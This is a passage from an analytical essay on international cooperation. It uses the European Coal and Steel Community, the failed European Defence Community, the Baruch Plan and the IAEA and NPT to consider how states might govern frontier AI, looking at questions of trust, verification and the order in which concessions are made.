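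The ECSC High Authority's *Activities of the Community* (1953) gives the scheme's initial sums. Only West Germany and the Netherlands clearly had below-average costs. Their mines paid a levy of 1.10 per cent, or 0.55 marks a ton in Germany. The levy supplied half of the scheme's 33 million units of account (each worth one US dollar), with 13.5 million going to Belgian mines and 3 million to the Sulcis mines in Sardinia. The Belgian and Italian governments supplied the other half. Belgium had the right to keep its coal market separate for the five years, but by 1953 the price gap had narrowed so much that Belgium joined at once.

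Compensation for Belgian mines came with conditions. In 1955 the High Authority cut the price of some Belgian coal and reduced or withdrew compensation for mines that needed it less. The Belgian mine owners sued. In *Fédération Charbonnière de Belgique v High Authority* (1956), the Court of Justice accepted that Belgian coal cost more because of difficult geology, years without investment and high wages. But it held that compensation should only offset these disadvantages, not guarantee the mines their old income. It also held that the High Authority could fix Belgian prices, even though no clause expressly gave it that power, because otherwise a mine might profit by keeping its prices high and accepting a smaller payment.

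An independent body set the terms and a court upheld them, so the German and Dutch mine owners did not have to rely on the Belgians' good faith. But this arrangement could not make the Belgians use the time well. TIME's 1959 article *Western Europe Old Habits* reported that they had largely ignored pleas to modernise their mines and close the worst ones.

### How far the founders trusted each other

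There is little evidence that France trusted West Germany in the strict sense before the treaty. Poelmans writes that the Community's main aim was to prevent the German coal and steel industries from ever regaining their pre-war capacity. In a private memorandum to Schuman on 3 May 1950, Monnet warned that Germany was already asking to produce more steel and that France would object, then give in to the Americans. French negotiators also insisted that the Ruhr's coal cartel and large steel groups be broken up. The German side resisted until March 1951, when John McCloy, the American High Commissioner in Germany, forced a settlement.

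Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, had tried to reassure France in March 1950 by telling an American journalist that he favoured a complete union of the two countries. By Kydd's reasoning this should have changed few minds, because an untrustworthy chancellor could have said it just as easily. Breaking up the cartel was a sacrifice, but the Americans had insisted on it, so France could learn little about German intentions from it.

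The French National Assembly approved the treaty by 377 votes to 233 in December 1951, and the West German Bundestag approved it by 232 to 143 in January 1952. Each majority was about 62 per cent of the votes cast. Communists opposed the treaty in both countries, as did the Gaullists in France and the Social Democrats in West Germany. A deputy who feared Germany could reasonably prefer a High Authority to Allied controls that were about to lapse, so these majorities do not measure trust. In 1954 the same French Assembly rejected a common army with the Germans.

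Opinion polls do not settle the matter either. The American surveys that Merritt and Puchala collected in *Western European Perspectives on International Affairs* (1968) began only after the six had signed. They show French attitudes to West Germany warming over the following decade. This fits Hoffman's view that trust can follow an agreement, but prosperity and a common fear of the Soviet Union may also explain the change.

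The leaders, at least, had more shared politics than trust. Schuman, Adenauer and the Italian prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, were all Catholics and Christian Democrats, and could speak to one another in German. Wolfram Kaiser shows in *Christian Democracy and the Origins of European Union* (2007) that politicians from their parties had been meeting privately in Geneva since 1947. De Feo also stresses the Hague congress of May 1948, where Adenauer led the German delegation and many of the politicians came to respect one another.

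These ties excluded much of the left. The German Social Democrats voted against the treaty but took their seats in the Assembly, and in 1955 they joined Monnet's new committee to campaign for further integration. Haas described this kind of shift in loyalties.

France could manage with little trust in West Germany partly because West Germany was not yet fully sovereign. When Adenauer signed the treaty, the Allies' Occupation Statute still limited his government's powers, and it remained in force until 1955, nearly three years after the High Authority began work. The United States supported the project throughout. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, had urged Schuman in October 1949 to take the lead on Germany's future, and Marshall aid, the American programme for European recovery, required recipients to work together. In 1954 the United States lent the High Authority $100 million, more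 than twice what the general levy had raised in its first thirteen months.

In the assurance game, the allied troops in West Germany made misplaced trust much less dangerous for France. If West Germany had broken the bargain, France would have had powerful allies already in the country. No outside power could give the United States or China a similar guarantee today, which weakens the Community as evidence about a bargain between them.

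### Whether interest explains the plan

In *The Reconstruction of Western Europe, 1945–51* (1984), the economic historian Alan Milward argued that France proposed its plan to save Monnet's programme for modernising French industry, which depended on Ruhr coal and coke. He thought goodwill and ideals were not needed to explain it. He extended the argument in *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992), arguing that governments share some powers so that they can keep their promises to their own voters. The Belgian mines fit this theory well, because no Belgian government wanted to close them quickly and the Community helped to pay for a gradual closure.

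John Gillingham's *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945–1955* (1991) also begins with interests, but it pays more attention to American power and to the industrialists, who had run steel cartels across the Franco-German border between the wars. Gillingham regards the Community as a diplomatic success because it ended the struggle over the Ruhr, but as a disappointing regulator because the High Authority did not stop the big German firms from recombining.

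France's interest in coal does not fully explain why it chose a supranational body, because a long-term supply contract or a new cartel might also have secured the coal. In *A Certain Idea of Europe* (2003), Craig Parsons points out that French politicians in the same parties, under the same pressures, disagreed about which kind of arrangement to seek. He concludes that Schuman's own ideas determined France's choice.

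Moravcsik's theory suggests why a French minister who cared only about coal might still have wanted a court and a High Authority. A recovered Germany could have broken a supply contract more easily than it could have defied those institutions. But if the advantage was so clear, it is odd that so many French politicians did not see it. The most likely explanation is that interest made some bargain with Germany attractive to almost any French government, but this one needed a minister willing to give up national control.

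### Why Britain stayed out

Before negotiations began, France asked every country to accept the principle of an authority with binding powers. Monnet feared that otherwise the negotiators would reduce his plan to one more committee of governments. The British cabinet refused on 2 June 1950. According to De Feo, Britain rejected the High Authority but understood what it might lead to and offered to join the talks with a special status, which the six refused. The Dutch also had doubts, but they accepted the principle while reserving the right to withdraw if it proved unworkable.

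Britain had less to gain than France. It mined about as much coal as the six put together, so it did not need the Ruhr's. The Labour government had nationalised the mines three years earlier and was about to nationalise steel, and it did not want to hand either industry to officials it could not instruct. It also put its ties with the Commonwealth and the United States ahead of those with the Continent.

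Britain had much less reason to fear France than France had to fear Germany, but it still would not accept being outvoted, so distrust is a poor explanation for its refusal to join. Stafford Cripps argued that a full political federation would have to come first, which proved wrong when the six founding members set up the High Authority without one.

In August 1950 British delegates to the Council of Europe proposed an intergovernmental body instead, but only the Scandinavians supported it. A British mission nevertheless arrived in Luxembourg on 1 September 1952, only three weeks after the High Authority started work, to seek what the British government called an "intimate and lasting association" with it.

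The French demand kept Britain, western Europe's largest coal producer, out of the Community, but it protected the central idea of the plan. Some details still changed. The Benelux countries feared an authority that answered to no government, so they insisted on adding the Council of Ministers, which Monnet had not planned.

### The coal crisis of 1959

While coal was scarce, the High Authority rarely had to ask a government for anything painful. But by 1958, oil and cheap American coal were taking customers from the Community's mines. TIME reported that more than 14 million tons of surplus coal lay in the Ruhr and 7 million in Belgium, and that 20,000 Ruhr miners had lost their jobs.

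If demand fell far enough, the treaty allowed the High Authority to declare a "manifest crisis", give each firm a production quota, restrict imports and fine firms that produced too much. But it first needed the Council's consent. According to CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, the High Authority sent the Council a plan on 11 May 1959, and the ministers voted on it three days later.

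In *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, Laybourn (1959) reported for the French newspaper *Le Monde* that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for the plan and the three largest members voted against it. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997), however, describes all six governments as opposed to direct intervention. Laybourn is probably right about the vote, because he reported from Strasbourg the next day and describes the chairman having to press Luxembourg's hesitant minister for a clear answer.

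The voting rules made France and West Germany decisive. A proposal needed the support of four of the six governments, including at least one whose country produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only France and West Germany produced that much. If the vote was tied three to three, the proposal needed both of them. The other four governments could not outvote France and West Germany together, but the quotas would have passed if either had changed sides.

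Each government had its own reasons. The French objected that cutting their output to help the Belgians would mean "exporting unemployment into France", as TIME quoted them. Ludwig Erhard, the West German economics minister, preferred to tax American coal, and Italy wanted to keep buying it. Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, said that a supranational authority should not restrict the output of individual firms, although the treaty expressly allowed it. CVCE puts much of the blame on Charles de Gaulle's return to power in 1958, after which the French government no longer accepted the High Authority's supranational role.

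The treaty left the decision to the Council, so no government broke it. But governments that had accepted the High Authority's power over prices and cartels would not let it decide whose miners stopped work. The chairmen of the Assembly's cross-border party groups wanted an emergency session, but the Assembly had no say over quotas. This supports the weak claim about shared politics. Shared politics was strong enough for governments to accept common rules in good years, but not strong enough to make French or German voters accept job losses for Belgium's sake.

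The Council still approved a package that evening to help Belgium, which had threatened to cut its coal market off from the Community's. The High Authority's fund for Belgian miners on short time rose from $2 million to $5 million, and the Authority agreed to pay part of the labour costs of closing pits. The Belgian government received permission to subsidise lower coal prices.

CVCE concludes that the episode damaged the High Authority's image and influence. The High Authority spent its last years dealing with coal case by case, and in 1967 the European Commission took over its work. The power to declare a crisis survived, and the Commission used it in October 1980, during a slump in steel, to set compulsory quotas for steel firms. The governments consented after West Germany dropped its objections.

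## The rejection of the European Defence Community, 1954

The Korean War pushed the six governments into planning a common army while they were still negotiating over coal and steel. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States feared a similar attack in Europe and pressed its allies to let West Germany rearm. France could hardly refuse its main protector, but it did not want a German army so soon after the German occupation. In October its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed putting German soldiers into a European army instead. *An Uncommon Community* (Dwan, 1996) describes his plan as modelled on the one for coal and steel, and Jean Monnet had a large part in both.

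The six states signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in Paris on 27 May 1952. Five of the six men who signed it, including Schuman and Adenauer, had also signed the coal and steel treaty a year earlier. The French National Assembly rejected the defence treaty in 1954. The states, institutions and leaders' networks were largely the same in both cases, so comparing them shows, as nearly as history allows, what changes when states pool armed forces instead of industry.

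### What the common institutions could decide

The treaty would have banned member states from keeping national armies, with some exceptions (U.S. Senate, *European Defense Community Treaty*, 1952, English text). Their soldiers would have worn a common uniform and served under a Commissariat with the same size, voting rule and independence from governments as the High Authority for coal and steel. A Council of Ministers would have kept control of the most sensitive matters.

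| Decision | Who would take it |
|---|---|
| Training and military schools | The Commissariat |
| Licences to make, trade or research weapons | The Commissariat, under rules approved by two thirds of the Council |
| Stationing troops in a country that objects | The Commissariat, if two thirds of the Council agree |
| Dividing the budget between uses | The Council, by two thirds |
| Total budget and each country's share | The Council, unanimously |
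| Length of military service | The Council, unanimously |
| Appointing senior commanders | The Commissariat, with the Council's unanimous consent |
| Mobilisation | Each member state |
| Command in wartime | The Supreme Commander of NATO, the American-led Atlantic alliance |

When the treaty required a two-thirds majority, the votes of five ministers were always enough, so the other five countries could outvote France on where its money went, but not on how much it paid. The Assembly was the same as the coal and steel community's, with nine extra members. It could dismiss the Commissariat, as it could the High Authority, and propose changes to the budget that did not increase the total. It also had six months to draw up plans for an elected assembly that might become part of a European federation.

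The Commissariat had its greatest powers over arms firms, which could not make, import, export or research weapons without its licence. It could demand information directly from firms and send agents to check it. At its request, the Court could fine a firm up to fifty times the value of weapons the firm had made illegally.

### Who gave up what

The treaty forbade discrimination between members, but its exceptions to the ban on national armies helped some more than others. A country could keep national forces to defend territories outside Europe. France had an empire and was fighting a war in Indochina, so it would keep an army of its own there and in Africa. West Germany had no such territories, so it would have almost no national forces apart from police.

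France would have given up more than West Germany in another sense, because it already had an army. According to the historian Harold James, France would have supplied 14 of the Community's 43 divisions, and West Germany and Italy 12 each. France would have needed the agreement of NATO's Supreme Commander to withdraw any of its divisions for an emergency in the empire. West Germany, which had no soldiers yet, would also have had the same voting weight as France in the Council during the first years.

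Under Pleven's first plan, the Germans would have had to concede much more. It provided for a force of 100,000 men that mixed nationalities at battalion level, which would have left no large German units. The historian Mourlon-Druol describes how German negotiators then removed the clauses that discriminated against them. West Germany gained the right to a defence ministry, and a board replaced the single commissioner, who would presumably have been French. Each change made the treaty fairer but reduced its chances of approval in Paris.

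### The vote of 30 August

French governments put off the vote for more than two years because they doubted they could win it. Pierre Mendès-France, who became prime minister in June 1954, asked the other five countries to make the treaty less supranational. Four of them had already ratified it, and at a conference in Brussels in August the five refused most of the changes he wanted. He then put the treaty before the Assembly without recommending it or making it a question of confidence in his government.

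The treaty's supporters expected to lose, so they moved to adjourn the debate for more talks. Its opponents replied with a *question préalable*, a motion to reject a bill without debating it. Mendès-France persuaded both sides to withdraw their motions. But the Journal officiel's *Débats de l'Assemblée nationale du 30 août 1954* (1954) records that the next morning Alfred Chupin, a supporter of the treaty, revived the motion to adjourn, complaining that nobody had consulted him before withdrawing it. An opponent, General Aumeran, immediately revived the motion to reject, which took precedence under the Assembly's rules. It passed that evening by 319 votes to 264, before Schuman or Pleven could defend the treaty.

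TIME's *FRANCE*, a report on the vote, gives the party figures. All 99 Communists voted against the treaty, as did 67 of the 73 Gaullists, the followers of Charles de Gaulle. Schuman's Christian Democrats supported it by 86 to 2. The other parties split, and 53 of the 105 Socialists defied their leaders to vote against the treaty.

If 28 of those Socialists had voted the other way, the treaty would have survived the vote. TIME thought Mendès-France could conceivably have got it passed had he tried, since he was popular after making peace in Indochina. His defenders replied that after a full debate the majority against it would have grown to about 115. The estimate suited their case, but the treaty's supporters had themselves tried to delay, which suggests that they had counted the votes and reached a similar conclusion.

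### Why the Assembly refused

The same Assembly had approved the coal and steel treaty in December 1951, so a good explanation of the rejection has to account for the different result. The elections of June 1951, which Mourlon-Druol notes had strengthened the Gaullists and cost the pro-European parties seats, came before both votes, so they do less to explain it.

He also stresses that the danger seemed to have passed. Stalin died in March 1953 and the Korean War ended that July, which made German soldiers look less necessary. But after Stalin's death, the Dutch lower house still approved the treaty by 75 to 11, the Belgian lower house by 148 to 49 and Luxembourg's parliament by 47 to 3. Germany had occupied all three countries during the war, so neither the reduced danger nor memories of occupation can by themselves explain the French vote.

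France thought it had more independence to lose than these countries did. The Dutch and Belgians could not have defended themselves alone in any case. France regarded itself as one of the three great powers of the West. *Paris from EDC to WEU* (1957) observes that earlier schemes, including the one for coal and steel, had left this rank and most of France's sovereignty intact.

Édouard Herriot, an 82-year-old former prime minister, gave the main speech against the treaty and said the essential objection was the loss of sovereignty. He complained that the treaty would cut the French army in two, take a quarter of military spending out of parliament's control and stop the president from appointing generals. He argued that a people lost control of its diplomacy when it lost control of its army. He exaggerated in places. For example, he listed the length of military service among the losses,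 although France would have had a veto over it. He also called it "monstrous and ridiculous" that commissioners could take no instructions from their own governments, although the Assembly had accepted the same rule for coal and steel.

Distrust of Germany made this loss seem much worse. Herriot said that the Community might not be the end of France if France's partner had not deceived it several times. He feared that a reunited Germany could leave the Community and bargain with Russia, while France had no clear right to leave as well. This was a commitment problem, because Adenauer could not bind the government of a future reunited Germany. The coal and steel treaty also ran for fifty years, but if Germany had broken it, France would still have had its own army.

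The Communists also gave the German danger as their main objection. Their newspaper, in an article reproduced by CVCE (1997), reported that the French had opposed the treaty mainly to condemn a new German army "in any shape or form". But the Communists were also loyal to Moscow, which wanted no western army at all. Without their 99 votes the motion would have failed by 220 to 264, so the result is a poor measure of how much the French distrusted Germany.

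Britain's absence mattered because it would have left France alone with Germany as the strongest members. Britain signed an agreement in April 1954 to cooperate with the Community but would not join, and Herriot said that this refusal alone would have made him vote against the treaty. The war in Indochina probably did more to delay the treaty than to defeat it, since the war had been over for a month by the time of the vote. CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* reports that the nationalist right feared weakening the army further while it was losing the war, and *Treaty Establishing the European Defense Community* (1953) notes French attacks on the clause about withdrawing troops for use in the empire.

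The best explanation is therefore that France was giving up something it valued more than coal, to a partner it still feared. Misplaced trust would also have done far more harm. If the payoff from holding back alone in the assurance game is −4 instead of 0, the required probability that the other side will cooperate rises from 2/3 to 6/7. So France could easily have trusted its partner enough to share a coal market but not enough to share an army.

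### A German army after all

The governments found a substitute in less than two months. On 23 October 1954 they agreed to admit West Germany to NATO. They also agreed to admit West Germany and Italy to the alliance that Britain, France and the Benelux countries had formed in 1948, which became the Western European Union. West Germany would now have a national army under NATO command.

Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its own territory. West Germany also accepted limits on the size of its forces, and could build long-range missiles, strategic bombers or large warships only if two thirds of the Western European Union's council agreed. An Agency for the Control of Armaments would check stocks and factories on the Continent. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force there unless most of its partners agreed to their withdrawal,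 though it could withdraw them in an overseas emergency. The Union was mostly intergovernmental, though it decided a few matters by majority vote, and no common body would run the French army.

Even so, the Assembly at first rejected West Germany's admission to the Union, by 280 votes to 259. Mendès-France then staked his government on the result, which he had refused to do in August, according to TIME. He won by 289 to 251 on NATO and, at the end of December, by 287 to 260 on the Union.

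The substitute met two of Herriot's objections, since France kept its army and Britain took part. But in August the deputies could hope that a refusal would delay German rearmament, whereas by December Mendès-France was telling them that the allies would not negotiate again and that a refusal would leave France isolated. Comparing the two votes therefore does not show how much the supranational army alone had mattered. Opposition fell from 319 to 260, while support rose only from 264 to 287, which suggests reluctant acceptance more than enthusiasm. Many Christian Democrats, who had wanted the European army, would not vote for its replacement.

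As Mourlon-Druol points out, West Germany gained much more from the substitute than it would have gained from the treaty. The deputies who most feared German soldiers were clearly not afraid enough to accept common control, and by rejecting the treaty they helped give West Germany an army of its own.

### Whether frontier AI is closer to steel or to an army

There is a good case for comparing frontier AI to steel. Private companies make it and sell it mostly to civilian customers. Training it takes large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could in principle measure. A regulator could license companies, inspect them and fine them, as the High Authority did, without commanding soldiers. The six states pooled steel even though it had military uses.

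The case for comparing AI to an army rests on what governments expect AI to do. A model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software can also help to attack an enemy's. If officials believe that the most capable systems will decide who wins a war, they will react to a proposal for common control much as Herriot reacted to the treaty. They may also fear that a mistake would be irreversible. A country could import coal if it closed the wrong mine, but it might never catch up if it stopped its AI programme while a rival secretly continued.

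The answer also depends on what the international body would do. The Commissariat's power to license weapons research and inspect arms firms is the part of the 1952 treaty that most resembles AI regulation. Herriot did not include it in his list of lost powers, and the governments kept a weaker form of it in the Western European Union after giving up the common army. This suggests that states might accept inspection of AI companies well before they would accept a jointly run AI project that replaced their own. However, the strictest limits of 1954 fell on West Germany, a defeated country that needed its allies' consent to rearm. The United States and China are in a position much more like that of France, which did not need such consent and never let the agency check its nuclear weapons.

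Frontier AI may also become more like an army as it improves. If so, governments could agree more easily on a common regulator early, while they still see AI mainly as an industry. But they might defy that regulator once they see AI as the basis of their defence.

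## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the unequal nuclear bargain that followed

By 1946 atomic energy was clearly more dangerous than an ordinary industry like steel. The United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the previous August and was the only country with the bomb. Its government nevertheless proposed, in the Baruch Plan, to hand the most dangerous parts of the technology to an international authority with far more power than the one that later governed coal and steel in Western Europe. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Two decades later it helped write the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which controlled much less and treated its members much less equally. Almost every country has since joined that treaty.

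Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain how the radical idea of international control became American policy. The atomic bomb had frightened the public and much of the government, the Second World War had discredited ordinary diplomacy, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control. But much of the support was shallow, and some officials backed control only on terms that required the United States to give up very little.

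### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, in which governments would negotiate. To prepare the American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and the committee appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was its leading scientist. In March 1946 the consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

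The consultants did not think that inspectors could police a simple promise not to build bombs. The plants that make fuel for power stations can also make explosive material, so an inspector would have to work out what the owner intended. The consultants proposed forbidding governments and companies from running such plants, so that finding one would prove a violation, whatever the owner said it was for.

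An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would mine and refine the ore, run the plants that turned it into bomb material, and keep the stocks. Governments and companies could still do most kinds of research and run small reactors, and eventually power stations, with licences and fuel from the Authority. The Authority would also study atomic explosives so that it could recognise a new route to the bomb before anyone else took it.

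The consultants also planned for betrayal. Because the Authority could never defend a plant against the host country's army, they wanted to spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs. The others would also have time to respond, since the consultants thought the first government would need at least a year to make enough bombs to affect a war. In the assurance game, this arrangement reduces the harm from misplaced trust, much as early warning from inspectors does.

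The consultants hoped for good faith, but they distributed the plants so that a country could survive misjudging its partners. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) is therefore only half right to describe the scheme as regulation based on trust.

Their design relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel, or mixing in another form of uranium or plutonium to make the fuel useless for bombs. Other scientists doubted that this would work, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that it never has. Spreading the plants would also have brought every host country to within about a year of having a bomb, including those that had no nuclear industry before.

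### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the report's proposals for the Authority and the spread of plants, but was less definite than the report about who would own the mines.

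Baruch's main addition was a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto. The consultants had left punishment out because they saw it as a political matter on which they had no standing to advise. Baruch argued that a country which seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months or less, too little time for a long debate. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them unworkable.

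Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council agreed. They were probably right about enforcement, but removing the veto did a lot of political damage. The United States had insisted on a veto when it helped write the UN Charter a year earlier, because it would not let other countries order American forces into battle. Baruch was now asking the Soviet Union to give up the same protection. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic".

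The Soviet Union also had more reason than the United States to fear being outvoted. Most UN members were allied with or friendly to the United States, and a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation predicted that any control body would in practice be American. Soviet diplomats could not hope to win a later vote, as the losing side in a parliament can, and they shared no politics with the majority that would have made defeat easier to accept.

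Zaidi and Dafoe also count an early survey of Soviet uranium among Baruch's demands. However, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had already made such a survey the Authority's first job, and both plans called for it to cover the whole world. The survey would still have been a larger concession for the Soviet Union, which kept almost everything about its atomic programme secret, while the Americans had published a good deal about theirs.

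### Who would give up its advantage first

The great powers had agreed in Moscow in December 1945 that the Commission would work in stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began. According to Wu, the Soviet Union accepted this mainly in exchange for tying the Commission closely to the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. Baruch's plan would have kept the stages but removed much of what the Soviet Union had received in return for accepting them.

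Lilienthal's consultants had not wanted to write a timetable, because they thought it bad tactics to show distrust of the Soviet Union before talks began, but Acheson's committee insisted on one. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief wartime scientist, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept a large army, so the Americans would be the weaker side if they gave up the bomb in one step.

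On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counterproposal. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have banned the bomb first and left the means of control for later. Governments would have had three months to destroy their bombs and six to pass laws against violations, according to a newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand).

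| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey and control of uranium and thorium | The same | A ban on atomic weapons |
| End of American bomb-making | At some later stage | Once control works | At the start |
| Existing bombs | Left open | Disposed of once control works | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Run by the Authority | Run by the Authority | Left to national governments |
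| Punishment | Not covered | By the Security Council, without a veto | By each country's own courts, with the Security Council's veto intact |

Under the sequence the Americans proposed, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and inspectors near the start, while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. If the plan then collapsed, the United States would still have had its bombs and would have known more about Soviet targets, whose locations the Soviet government could not have made secret again. The consultants had assured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down at any point in the transition.

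Wallace made the same objection to Truman in July 1946. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards in the talks, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

The Americans would also have had to make an early concession, explaining some of the theory behind the plan before anyone could judge it. Acheson's committee estimated that this could save a capable country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. But the United States would have withheld the practical knowledge of how to build a bomb until the last stage.

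Gromyko's proposed sequence put the risk on the United States instead. It would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. The Americans could have rebuilt them, because they would have kept their plants and engineers, but they would have given up their best bargaining chip. The Soviet side acknowledged that nothing could guarantee a second treaty on control after the first one banned the bomb, and once the American bombs were gone, Moscow would have had little reason to sign it.

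So Gromyko's plan needed far more trust, in the strict sense, than Baruch's. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from the time, records his argument that only cooperation among nations can guarantee peace, not inspection. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, replied that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet the major powers then built up large stocks of such weapons.

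The United States could have offered a more even exchange by stopping bomb production when the surveys began and letting inspectors check its known plants. Kydd thinks moderate concessions of this kind can build trust. But Truman told Baruch in July that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm.

### The vote of December 1946

On 30 December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based largely on the American plan, including the ban on the veto. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko thought the plan violated the UN Charter and would probably oppose it in the Security Council.

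The vote was not binding because the Commission could only make recommendations. By then both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. Later that year the Soviet Union proposed letting the control body make some decisions by majority vote. The Americans did not pursue the proposal, though Wu cites the diplomatic historian Bechhoefer's view that it was worth exploring because it might have moved the argument away from the Security Council's veto.

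The Soviet Union vetoed the Commission's reports in the Security Council in 1948. The General Assembly approved the majority's plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, which could only confirm Moscow's fear of being outvoted. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and the talks stopped three months later.

### Whether more trust would have saved the plan

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think better diplomacy or a clearer plan probably would not have changed the result. Mistrust was one cause. The two governments had been quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the Americans had discovered that the Soviet Union was spying on their atomic programme.

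Stalin's position is the best evidence that trust alone would not have been enough. He personally controlled Soviet atomic policy, and after Hiroshima he committed himself fully to building a bomb. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

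If Stalin preferred having the bomb to a world in which nobody had it, he was not playing an assurance game, and no promise from Truman could have persuaded him to hold back. Gromyko's recollection forty years later leaves some doubt about Stalin's preference. Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, which suggests that Stalin wanted it regardless of what the Americans did. But he added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his, which suggests that Stalin might have wanted the bomb less if he had expected the Americans to disarm. Most of the other evidence supports the first reading, though Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

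More trust would have helped with inspection. Any inspection of the Soviet Union thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to attack, and several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured a preventive war before the Soviets had atomic weapons. Stalin would have needed considerable trust in the Americans before he could safely let them verify anything, which is a problem for the claim that verification can replace trust. Moscow accepted intrusive inspection by its rival only in the 1980s.

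American confidence in the nuclear monopoly did as much harm as distrust. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an ox-cart and American industry to a car. An early American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but it ended three years after Baruch's speech. In the earlier investment example, a state that expects to bear the yearly cost for ten years instead of three loses 19.54, more than the gains are worth, so the concession is not worthwhile even with complete trust. France struck a better bargain over German steel partly because it knew how soon its controls would end.

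The changes that Zaidi and Dafoe think might have rescued international control are all drastic. For example, the Soviet Union might have accepted a junior role, or it and the United States might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia. Equal military strength would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find, because neither side would have had to give up a monopoly. So the Baruch Plan shows that an unequal starting point makes the order of concessions much harder to settle, but not that distrust alone prevents agreement.

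Zaidi and Dafoe list many reasons not to apply the case directly to AI:

- Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies develop most AI.
- AI is already important to the economy and easier to acquire.
- Inspectors can detect nuclear tests and follow nuclear materials more easily than they can monitor AI.
- Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, extra bombs add little to its security. AI has no obvious point at which further improvement stops being useful.
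- Hiroshima made the danger plain, while the risk of an AI accident is harder to see and depends more on theory.

These differences suggest that controlling AI would be harder. Zaidi and Dafoe also name some that suggest it would be easier, such as less secrecy and less hostile great-power relations than in 1946. But they wrote in 2021, and leading AI companies now closely guard the weights of their best models.

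### Inspection without ownership

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. His proposal led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The agency promotes nuclear power and inspects nuclear material, but it does not own the world's mines or run dangerous plants. Summerscales points out that owning the mines had become impractical by then, because uranium had turned out to be more common than experts thought in 1946.

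Sharing nuclear technology was an inducement to accept the unequal bargain, but it sometimes strengthened weapons programmes. India and Pakistan both received help with civilian nuclear power and later built bombs.

The agency's limits are largely those that Lilienthal's consultants had predicted for a body that only inspected. For decades its inspectors concentrated on material governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to sign it.

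The IAEA relies on the UN Security Council to punish violators, so governments in effect kept the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove from such decisions. Anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" would have to say whether they accept the same limit.

### Five states keep their weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections to verify this. In return, it may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and receive help doing so, and the treaty requires all members to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament.

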